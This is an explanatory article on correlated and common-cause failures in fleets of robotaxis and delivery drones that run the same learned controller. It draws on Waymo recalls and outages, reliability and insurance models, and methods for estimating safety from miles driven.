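# Managing correlated failures in fleets of vehicles and drones that run the same learned controller

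## Why machines with the same controller fail together

A company that runs robotaxis or delivery drones usually installs the same driving or flying software on every machine. This lets it test and improve one system instead of thousands, but a mistake in that system is present on every machine. Engineers call failures correlated when several machines fail together, or for the same reason, more often than they would if each failed independently. If they can trace the failures to one cause, they call them common-cause failures.

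On 11 December 2023, two driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit the same pickup in Phoenix, Arizona, a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup, which faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across two lanes, and the truck kept going after the first collision. Neither car had a passenger and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo did not say whether a trained model or hand-written code made the prediction. Two human drivers might have made the same mistake, but each would have had to make it separately. The second Waymo car ran the same software as the first and met much the same scene, so a second collision was likely.

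Waymo had sent corrected software to its whole fleet by 12 January 2024. In February it filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the United States road-safety regulator. A manufacturer uses a recall to declare a safety defect and its remedy. For a fleet, the remedy is often only a software change.

### What the machines share

The shared controller is the driving or flying software, including its trained models. Every machine in a fleet runs an identical copy. A machine is one vehicle or aircraft, and the operator is the company that runs the fleet. Drivers and pilots are humans at the controls.

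Part of the controller is learned. Nobody can write a rule that picks out every cyclist in every light, so engineers collect a very large number of recorded examples and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network's outputs match the examples. There are often many millions of weights. Engineers cannot read the finished network like code to see what it treats as a cyclist, so they discover most of its mistakes by testing it. The rest of the controller is conventional code that programmers wrote and can inspect.

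| Task | In a car | In a drone | Usual construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finding vehicles, people, cones and signals in camera, radar and laser data | Finding obstacles and a clear landing spot | Mostly trained |
| Prediction | Estimating where other road users will go next | Estimating the paths of other aircraft | Often trained in cars, simpler in drones |
| Planning | Choosing a path and a speed | Choosing a route, a height and a landing approach | Trained models mixed with written rules |
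| Motion control | Turning the path into steering and braking | Turning the path into motor speeds and keeping the aircraft level | Mostly conventional |
| Supporting software | Maps, health checks, data links, calls for human help | The same, plus satellite navigation and battery monitoring | Mostly conventional |

Companies draw these lines in different places, and some train one large network to do most of the work from camera image to path.

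Every machine gets a copy of the same controller because training and testing are expensive and done centrally, while copying costs almost nothing. Each machine normally runs fixed weights until the operator sends an over-the-air update, which is new software delivered by a data connection. If each car learned on its own, the copies would become different and the operator would have to test every one. Recall reports reflect this uniformity. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo cars and lists the defect in 100 per cent of them. That share is often much lower in recalls of mechanical parts, because only some units in a batch are defective.

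A flaw that every machine shares won't necessarily cause failures across the fleet at the same time, because the machines operate under different conditions. Their cameras get dirty at different times, they drive on different streets, and during an update part of the fleet runs the old version for some days.

The machines also share an operating domain (technically, an operational design domain), which is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and times in which they are approved to work. An operator can narrow the domain without changing the driving software. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to bar all 3,791 cars from conditions with a raised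 risk of flooded fast roads. The car evidently detected the hazard but responded wrongly, and Waymo did not disclose whether the response came from a trained model or a written rule.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo's fleet is the best documented, because recall reports state how many cars they cover. The count was 1,212 in May 2025, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put it at 4,488 in November 2026. The cars are concentrated in a few cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, repeats Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, so hundreds of cars with the same controller can encounter a local event at once. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars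 By The End Of 2027*. The November count is just over half the 2026 target.

Waymo provides more than 95 per cent of robotaxi rides in the United States, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, a summer 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, are also expanding their services (Hively, 2026, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*). Firm 2026 fleet counts are hard to find for Tesla, the delivery-drone companies and Baidu, the Chinese technology company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis. Over a hundred Baidu cars froze simultaneously in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, so its fleet had at least that many. Gioino (2026), who reported the freeze in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, gives no technical cause.

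Many machines can fail together because their shared controller has a flaw, a single outside event triggers the same response in all of them, or a service they all use breaks down.

### A flaw that surfaces one machine at a time

The best-described case began on 20 August 2025, when Waymo released a software update with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. By mid-September it had deployed the update broadly. The controller already had features to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. These had not caused this problem before, but combined with the new predictions, they could make a car that had stopped for a school bus wrongly classify itself as an obstruction and start moving again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September and received 12 citations over the following weeks, though no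 car hit anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, covers 3,067 cars, all of them defective.

Waymo did not say whether the new prediction method was a trained model. Its account does show that the fault lay in how two parts of the controller worked together. Each part may well have looked sound when engineers tested it alone.

A flaw of this kind can be rare for any one car and still appear often across the fleet, because the fleet drives so much. The forecasting site FutureSearch puts Waymo's driverless mileage at 6 million miles a week in November 2026, or about 860,000 a day. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and the country has about 240 million licensed drivers. That is roughly 13,750 miles a year per driver, or under 700,000 miles in fifty years of driving. If the fleet drives on similar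 roads, a situation that an average driver meets once in a lifetime will therefore occur about once a day somewhere in the fleet.

Such failures also occur at an uneven rate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026, five times on 19 April and seven times on 18 May. The flaw was present in 3,871 cars throughout, and particular roadworks triggered it in several of them on the same day. Failures may also cluster in one place, as with the towed pickup in Phoenix or the two delivery drones that struck the same crane in Arizona in 2025.

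### One event, many identical responses

Machines can also fail together when each is doing what its designers intended. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights over a wide area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask for confirmation from remote assistance staff, who answer a machine's questions or confirm its choices from a distance. This precaution causes little delay when one car meets one broken light. That day 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but from about 5 pm requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service shortly before 6 pm.

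In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those eleven hours. The number overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes cars stopped in ordinary congestion. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw a failure of operational management, and apparently not of the cars' software. Waymo gave largely the same explanation, saying that it had set up the confirmation procedure in its early days and had not adapted it to its current fleet size. The public record therefore suggests that the problem was operating procedure, although Waymo has not said which part of the controller generated the requests.

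Machines can also fail together when it is hard to find fault even with the procedure they follow. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that about a dozen Waymo cars sat in gridlock in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, some until their batteries ran flat. The article mentions traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures, but no faulty component.

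Vehicles with identical habits can also block one another. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, the law professors Smith and Wansley recall a ride in which their Waymo could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it did not make room, and there were more Waymos ahead and behind. During the blackout, some robotaxis blocked others. A commentary published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the operator's procedures treat each car as independent.

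### Loss of a shared service

Most fleets depend on something external, such as a cloud server, a mobile network, a map or a satellite positioning signal. If it fails, machines with faultless driving software can stop together. In San Francisco in June 2022, nearly 60 cars run by Cruise, a General Motors robotaxi subsidiary that has since closed, became disabled over a 90-minute period after they lost contact with a company server, according to internal messages revealed in Wired's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) and quoted in SFist's *GM Cruise Robotaxis Froze and Blocked SF Streets Far More Frequently* (2022). OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Cause Traffic Chaos in San Francisco After Connectivity Failure* (2023) records that at least 10 Cruise cars blocked traffic in August 2023 after losing their internet connection.

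In both cases, the recorded cause is a communications failure. Whether a lost connection leaves a car in the middle of the street depends on its fallback manoeuvre, which is what a machine does when it cannot continue safely. Cruise's cars evidently stayed where they were. A map error would be less obvious, because it would mislead every machine relying on the map at that spot without breaking a connection or raising an alarm. The map might lack a new mast, for example, or show a closed lane as open.

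The San Francisco blackout also partly belongs in this section. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the mobile network failed along with the traffic lights. The vehicles also shared a remote assistance service, which ran out of capacity. No public data separates the delay caused by the network from the delay caused by the queue for remote assistance.

### Human drivers, and the benefit of sharing

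If 829 human drivers were at the same dark traffic lights, some would wait too long and others would push in, but they would not all be waiting for the same small staff to answer. Human failures are also correlated, because ice, fog or a holiday evening's drinking raises many drivers' risk at once, and all drivers share the limits of human eyesight and reaction time. But they are less correlated than the failures of machines with the same controller. People have learned on different roads and are tired at different hours, so a sight that deceives one driver often does not deceive the next.

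A fleet could therefore have fewer crashes per mile than the same number of human drivers and still have more days on which many cars fail together. Issues in Science and Technology criticizes the standard of "fewer crashes than human drivers" for a similar reason, because it can hide failure patterns specific to machines. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses illegally. That comparison is fair for averages, but it doesn't account for how failures cluster.

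Sharing a controller also has a large benefit, because the whole fleet can be corrected after one car's mistake. A human driver who gets a ticket for passing a school bus may learn from it, but other drivers mostly will not. After the flood incident, Waymo changed the rules for 3,791 cars within a day based on one car's experience, and it delivered its school-bus correction to every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025. After the blackout, it added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals and a way to mark a whole region as without power.

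A fast repair can still be wrong. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars into whether the school-bus update had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An inadequate repair reaches every machine just as a good one does, and the original school-bus flaw had also arrived in an update.

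### Which component failed

Published investigations seldom establish whether a learned component was at fault. Waymo left the cause field blank in both the flood report and the construction-zone report. Elsewhere in the construction-zone report, it wrote that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the zone. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception error, probably in a trained model. Misplaced priority would be a planning error, which might come from a model, a written rule or the interaction between them. According to Issues in Science and Technology, companies are not required to publish more than brief accounts of their accidents. Tesla's summaries in the federal database are redacted.

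The distinction affects how an operator should fix the problem. Programmers can correct a written rule and check what else depends on it. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the original fault, so the operator has to test much more than the fault itself. If the trouble was in communications or staffing, as it seems to have been in San Francisco, new driving software may not be the main remedy.

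## How correlation changes the risk of a fleet

Running one controller on every machine can make more of them fail at the same time, but it does not by itself change how many failures an operator should expect over a long period. A fleet that averages four failures a day might have between zero and ten on almost every day if its machines fail independently. With the same average, a fleet whose failures are correlated might run for years without any and then have every machine fail in one afternoon.

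### The mean and the spread

If each of the N machines in a fleet has the same probability p of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures that day is N p, whether or not the failures are correlated. This is because the number of failures is a sum with one term per machine, 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each term has mean p, and the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

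The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. One machine has a variance of p (1 − p). For the whole fleet, we add the variances of all the machines and then the covariance of every pair, which measures how far two machines tend to fail on the same days. If every pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the two always fail together, each covariance is r p (1 − p). There are N (N − 1) ordered pairs, so:

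variance = N p (1 − p) + N (N − 1) r p (1 − p) = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The term in square brackets is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance, and it grows with the size of the fleet. In a fleet of 4,000 machines, a correlation of 0.00025 doubles the variance, even though it is too weak to detect by watching two machines.

The table uses 4,000 machines, somewhat fewer than Waymo had in November 2026, and a failure probability of 0.001 a day.

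| Correlation r | Mean per day | Standard deviation | A pattern that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | Between 0 and 10 failures on 997 days in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 13 | About 3 failures on 99 days in 100, and about 130 on the other day |
| 1 | 4 | 126 | No failures on 999 days, and all 4,000 machines on one |

In a fleet of 4,000 machines, even a correlation of 0.01 between failures means that when one machine fails, each of the others has about a 1.1 per cent chance of failing that day, up from 0.1 per cent. The operator should then expect about 44 more failures, instead of the four expected if failures were independent.

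Correlation also removes a benefit of size. If failures are independent, the number of failures varies less relative to its mean as the fleet grows. The standard deviation is half the mean for 4,000 machines and less than a quarter of it for 20,000, the number Waymo reportedly wants by the end of 2027. With r at 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3.2 times the mean for both fleet sizes.

In practice, two cars in the same city will be more strongly correlated than two cars in different cities. The formula still works if r is the average over all pairs. A fleet with 1,000 cars in each of four cities would have the same standard deviation of about 13 if the correlation were 0.04 within each city and zero between cities.

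Failures in real fleets cluster. Seven of Waymo's 13 recorded entries into construction zones happened on one day, though the 13 spanned 38 days from first to last. If the entries had been independent and equally likely on each of those days, the chance of any day having seven would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers faced this problem in nuclear plants long before robotaxis existed. A plant may have two emergency pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood or a maintenance error can stop both. The beta-factor model is a simple way to calculate the effect. Engineers assign a fraction of each unit's total failure probability, called beta, to causes that make every unit fail at once, and treat the rest as independent.

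Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, each with a probability of 0.001 of failing when needed. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail once in a million demands. If beta, the share of a pump's failures that come from a common cause, is 5 per cent, a common cause stops both with a probability of 0.00005, which makes a joint failure about fifty times as likely. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the common cause would stop that one too.

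*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this model to the computers inside one self-driving car. In one of the four designs compared, three channels each do the whole driving task, and simple voting devices pass on an output that a majority agrees on. The channels run different software, but the model still includes causes that disable two or all three of them. If two channels make the same dangerous error, the voters can pass it on to the steering and brakes.

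The model gives odd results for a fleet. With 4,000 machines, a daily failure probability of 0.001 and a beta of 1 per cent, the operator would see about four failures on an ordinary day and lose all 4,000 machines about once in 274 years. The correlation r between two machines is about 0.01 and the standard deviation of daily failures is about 13, the same as for the fleet in the table with 130 failures every hundredth day. An operator would prepare very differently for these two possibilities, so the operator needs to know more than r.

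Real fleet events usually affect more than one machine but not the whole fleet. Cruise's server outage disabled dozens of cars, and the towed pickup in Phoenix involved two. Engineers can replace beta with separate fractions for causes that hit two units, three units and so on. This is manageable for three channels, but a fleet of 4,000 would need thousands of fractions, and nobody has the data to estimate them. It is more practical to model outside shocks that arrive at some rate and give each machine some probability of failing. The pattern with 130 failures comes from such a model, with a 1 per cent chance of a bad day and a roughly 3 per cent chance that any given machine fails on that day.

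Fleets also differ from backup systems in what counts as a failure. A plant with two pumps is safe as long as one works. A robotaxi in Phoenix cannot take over for one that drives into a flood in another city, so the operator needs to know how many machines will fail, not just whether all of them will.

The right beta depends on the length of time considered. Almost none of Waymo's school-bus violations coincided within any given minute, but they all had the same cause. An engineer could therefore justify a beta close to 0 over a minute or close to 1 over the whole period for the same flaw. Drago and colleagues also assume constant failure rates and no repairs. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing designs, but a fleet's software keeps changing.

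### One unknown failure rate

So far, this section has assumed that the failure probability is known. For a new controller it is uncertain, and because all the machines run the same controller, they will all be either safer or more dangerous than expected.

Suppose engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a new controller will crash once per million miles and a 10 per cent chance that it will crash ten times per million miles. A fleet that drives 300 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's current pace, will then have either about 300 crashes a year or about 3,000. The weighted average is 570, but no fleet with this controller would have close to 570 crashes in a year. A large population of human drivers who cover the same distance, 90 per cent of them with the low crash rate and 10 per cent with the high one, would have about 570 crashes, give or take about 25, because their differences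 average out.

Uncertainty about the fleet's true crash rate does not average out over time, because the rate is the same every day. This differs from failures bunching on bad days, since the crashes could be completely independent of one another once the true rate is fixed. An analyst who calculated the spread for one day and then treated the year's 365 days as independent would get an annual standard deviation of about 50 crashes, when the correct figure is about 810.

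Evidence can reduce this uncertainty. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat a self-driving car's unknown failure rate as a random variable and use Bayes' theorem to update its distribution as the car drives more miles. In the example, the fleet covers a million miles in little more than a day. If it has only one crash in that distance, the probability of the high rate falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 7,000.

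Evidence about rarer events takes longer to collect. If the possible rates were 1 and 10 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need four months to collect the same amount of evidence, and about ten people would have died by then if the higher rate were the true one. Test miles before launch can provide some of the evidence, but rare events require a great many of them.

Using only two possible rates has some mathematical basis. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who can justify only a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the controller meets its target, together with a lowest rate that current technology could achieve. Many probability distributions fit that belief. The researchers prove that the most cautious conclusion about whether the controller is safe enough comes from a distribution with only two rates.

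In Zhao and colleagues' basic model, every mile has the same independent chance of a failure. That may not be a good approximation after a major software update or a move to another country. For those cases, they put a joint probability distribution on the failure rates before and after the change, so that earlier experience still counts, but less.

### Failures before anyone acts

A shared flaw keeps causing failures until the operator does something about it. The expected number is:

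failures before action = rate per mile × fleet miles per day × detection delay in days

The detection delay runs from the first failure of a given kind until the operator acts on it, so the formula counts only the failures after the first.

If a flaw causes one failure per million miles, a fleet that drives 860,000 miles a day would have about nine failures before an operator who takes ten days to act does so. If the fleet grew to 20,000 cars and each car's daily mileage stayed the same, the same delay would mean about 38 failures. To keep the number at nine, the operator would have to act in a little over two days.

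Part of the delay in correcting a shared fault shrinks as the fleet grows. If engineers need to see five failures before they recognise a pattern, a fleet that drives four times as far each day will reach five in a quarter of the time, although five failures will still have happened. Investigating the fault, deciding what to do and sending out a correction does not get faster as the fleet grows, so the number of failures during that time increases in proportion to the fleet's mileage.

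Delays have varied widely even within one company. Waymo acted on the flood incident the same day, but its school-bus correction reached the cars 44 to 56 days after the first known violation. At the same failure rate and daily mileage, a delay of that length results in about fifty times as many failures as a one-day delay.

Only the miles driven with the flawed software count, so updating a small part of the fleet first also reduces exposure. The formula still gives only an average, and the actual number of failures may be far higher if one set of roadworks can cause seven cars to fail in a day.

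### When the spread matters

If each failure does the same harm however many others happen that day, the way failures are spread across days makes no difference to the total harm over many years. A dented bumper costs about the same to repair on a day with many failures as on a day with few. The spread matters when failures on the same day require something limited, such as road space, tow trucks or ambulances.

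Suppose a city's towing crews can clear 20 stranded cars a day. If the fleet averages four independent failures a day, the crews will practically never fall behind. If it instead has about three failures on most days and 130 on one day in a hundred, three or four times a year more than 100 cars will still be in the road at the end of the day.

Roads have a particularly sharp threshold for how many cars can stop at once before traffic is blocked. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated an attack that stops many connected cars at once, wherever they are. Other drivers can weave around a few stopped cars. But if two cars in adjacent lanes stop with their centres less than 14 metres apart, nobody can pass between them, and a chain of such pairs across all the lanes closes the road.

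The number of ways to form such a chain rises steeply with the number of stopped cars. For a three-lane road one kilometre long, their formula gives a closure probability below 0.1 per cent with one stopped car per lane and about 74 per cent with twelve per lane. If the same cars stopped over twelve days, one per lane each day, the expected number of closures would be about eighty times lower.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to the street map of Manhattan. With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, people could still reach hospitals and fire stations from nearly everywhere. At about 13 per kilometre, the street network broke into disconnected pieces. Ordinary accidents stop far fewer cars than this, since New York City has recorded at most about 30 accidents at the same time.

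Current robotaxi fleets are probably too small to split a whole city's road network into disconnected parts. In the simulation, Manhattan as a whole stayed well connected with 2,500 stopped vehicles, about twice the estimated number of Waymo cars in San Francisco. But in one run, those vehicles blocked more than 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Fewer robotaxis could block a similar share of a district's roads if they gathered there, as they might after a concert or a fireworks display.

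Average safety or efficiency can improve while the worst case gets worse. In the traffic model of *Collective behavior and emergent risks in a model of human- and autonomously-driven vehicles* (2017), adding self-driving cars generally increased traffic flow, but disabling them all at once cut it to almost nothing, especially on crowded roads.

### How insurers see it

Most crashes are independent, so a motor insurer with many customers can predict its annual losses closely. Swiss Re's *Shifting gears in a changing landscape* describes motor insurance as historically low in volatility. Motor insurers pass less than 5 per cent of their risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

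Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023), in *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving*, adapt the standard actuarial method to robotaxis. They calculate the expected number of injury claims by dividing the planned miles by the expected miles per collision, then multiplying by the share of collisions for which the robotaxi is at least partly liable and by the probability of an injury. They get the spread by simulating the number of collisions with a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. They also assume that individual losses are independent, but admit this is doubtful because "there is only one driver at play here".

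The assumption greatly affects how much money an insurer must hold. Under a Poisson model with 570 expected crashes, only one year in a hundred will have more than about 626. If all the cars share a controller whose rate is either 1 or 10 crashes per million miles, that one-in-a-hundred threshold is about 3,070. Otuteye and colleagues explain that volatility strongly influences the risk load, the part of a premium that insurers charge on top of expected losses. Two fleets with the same expected number of crashes could therefore pay very different premiums.

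Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the risk that a single event triggers claims on many policies at once. Hurricanes and earthquakes create this risk, but only within a limited area. The Royal Gazette quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re as warning that a flaw in one widely used AI model could cause claims from thousands of unrelated customers simultaneously. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that the broker considers this risk difficult to model with existing methods. *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, from Tom's Hardware, cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thinks the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million or $500 million but not a thousand losses at once.

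Some insurers are already withdrawing from AI coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. It compares a failure of a widely used model to terrorism or a pandemic and proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

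These warnings are mainly about general-purpose AI models in business and apply only partly to robotaxis. A robotaxi operator owns or runs the whole fleet, so its insurer can know that every car has the same controller. The largest documented fleet failures were also stoppages, which probably lead to much smaller claims than crashes. Insurers would find accumulation harder to notice if one supplier sold its controller to several carmakers and those carmakers' customers bought insurance from dozens of companies.

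It may also be unclear which insurance policy pays. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* expects actuaries to consider far fewer claims, higher costs per claim and a shift from drivers' liability to product liability. It attributes the San Francisco gridlock of December 2025 to software overloaded with unfamiliar information, whereas Waymo's account pointed mainly to an outdated procedure for remote assistance. If people had been hurt, that disagreement might have affected which insurer had to pay.

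### The case for putting the mean first

A death in an isolated crash is just as bad as a death on a day with fifty other crashes. If a controller reduces total deaths, it seems perverse to reject it because the remaining deaths are clustered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) makes a related proposal that lawmakers might ease the rules for demonstrably safer technologies, such as future autonomous vehicles, while tightening oversight of AI agents and cyber risks.

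Suppose human drivers would have 1,200 crashes over the fleet's 300 million miles. The controller with two possible rates would have 570 on average. If a regulator banned it because of the 10 per cent chance of 3,000 crashes, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the ban led to 900 avoidable crashes.

The bad outcome also doesn't have to last a whole year. If the operator recognises the high crash rate after a million miles and stops the fleet, there will be about ten crashes instead of 3,000. No authority could take the worst tenth of human drivers off the road that quickly. This is a strong reply to worries about shared uncertainty if failures are frequent enough for the operator to detect the high rate and someone is willing to stop the cars.

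The argument is much weaker for blocked roads, because the harm per failure rises with the number of failures. Averaging the harm instead of the number of failures resolves part of the dispute. In the beta-factor example, the day on which all 4,000 machines fail comes once in 274 years and contributes only about 1 per cent of the expected failures. But if each failure that day did a hundred times as much harm as usual because ambulances could not get through, that day would account for half of the expected harm. No operator has nearly enough years of data to measure how likely such a day is.

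## Testing the shared controller and testing each machine

Operators cannot wait for rare failures to happen before estimating how likely they are, so they test the shared controller for faults that every machine has and test each machine for faults of its own, such as a slightly misaligned camera.

### What miles without a failure prove

Because every machine runs the same version, an operator can add up the fleet's mileage. A thousand cars that each drive 1,000 miles provide roughly the same evidence about the controller as one car that drives a million. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n per mile, where n is the total number of miles driven.

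The rule follows from a short calculation. If the controller fails with probability p on each mile, independently of the other miles, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very close to e^(−pn). The limit is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

If the rate were any higher, a clean record would have been less than 5 per cent likely. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on how good the controller seemed before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

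Zhao and colleagues compare their results with a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), who asked how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013 the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

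Fleets have since grown enough that the figure no longer looks out of reach. The table uses Waymo's November 2026 pace of about 6 million miles a week.

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free miles | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 crash per million miles | 3 million | 3.5 days |
| Fewer deaths per mile than human drivers in 2013 | 275 million | 46 weeks |
| Less than a tenth of that death rate | 2.75 billion | Almost 9 years |
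| Less than a hundredth of it | 27.5 billion | 88 years |

To be likely to pass such a test, a controller needs a true failure rate well below the limit. If its rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of covering the distance without a failure. The test can continue after a single failure, but the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, which raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million.

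The operator also has to finish testing before the software changes. Waymo replaced the software that had the school-bus flaw after about three months. At the 2026 pace, the fleet would drive about 78 million miles in that time. Even if no one died, the operator could conclude only that the fleet's death rate was less than three and a half times that of human drivers.

Mileage is also a poor measure of evidence when failures depend on particular situations. A fleet that drove 275 million miles during the summer holidays would have encountered very few school buses. If 400 cars pass the same roadworks in a week, they test the controller on only one arrangement of cones.

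Engineers can get answers sooner by counting milder events, such as disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving stops and a human takes over. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analysed the disengagements that companies reported to California for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers initiated an average of 86 per cent of them, sometimes only out of caution. A fall in disengagements may therefore mean that the software has improved or that drivers trust it more. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements.

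### Counting what engineers knew before the road test

The rule of three leaves out what engineers learned before the cars went on the road. Zhao and colleagues include that knowledge by using conservative Bayesian inference. This method assumes the least favourable probability distribution that fits an assessor's limited belief. In their main example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that a car meets a design goal of one hundredth of the death rate for human drivers.

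Suppose the claim is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If nobody has died, the least favourable distribution puts 90 per cent of the probability at the goal and 10 per cent just above the human rate, because a car that is barely worse than a human driver can go much further without a death than a far more dangerous one.

Odds make the calculation easy. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and needs 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, and after n miles they have grown by a factor of e^((h − g)n), where h is the human death rate and g is the goal. The required distance is therefore:

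n = ln(19/9) / (h − g) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But an assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence that the car meets the goal needs 476 million miles, and one who starts with 95 per cent needs none. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the initial confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from a simple backup system, with no trained components, that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by established methods. For a large neural network with no such backup, 90 per cent confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would be hard to defend.

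The method becomes much stricter after a death. Suppose one person has died and the assessor, again with 90 per cent initial confidence in the goal, wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion miles, and the conservative one requires 3.88 billion. The least favourable distribution now assumes that a good car would be almost perfect. A death would then be nearly impossible, so it counts heavily against the car. Zhao and colleagues defend this strictness on grounds of public safety.

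### How much evidence survives an update

The same method can show how much an old version's safety record counts towards a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million, or three weeks of driving at Waymo's pace. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, or more than six months.

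Oddly, 170 million miles is more than the old version needed. The assessor had 90 per cent confidence in the old version's design, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. That leaves a 20 per cent chance that the new controller is more dangerous, and the miles driven with the old version are no evidence against this. An assessor with good independent reasons to trust the new design should use those too.

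Even 99 per cent confidence in an update may be too high. Waymo introduced its new prediction method to improve its cars' driving, but the method led them to pass stopped school buses. Few updates will stay in service long enough for operators to establish their safety from deaths alone, so operators rely mainly on tests they can repeat within days.

### Simulation, replay and track tests

Engineers can first test the trained models separately from the vehicles and drones. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) describe the usual procedure in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. Developers keep some recorded examples out of training, then measure how often the trained model gets them wrong. They may also add test examples of kinds that the training data lacked. If the model makes too many errors, they collect more data or train it differently. Retraining changes the weights, so they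 must repeat the measurement for every new model.

A good score applies only to scenes that resemble the recordings. If no car had recorded a pickup being towed backwards at an angle, the test examples would probably have lacked that scene, as the training examples did.

Testing models separately also misses faults in how the parts work together, such as the school-bus flaw. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, therefore test a complete driving system in simulation. They generate ordinary traffic from a statistical model of human driving, let the system drive through it, and rate the danger of the drive with one number, such as the shortest time to a collision.

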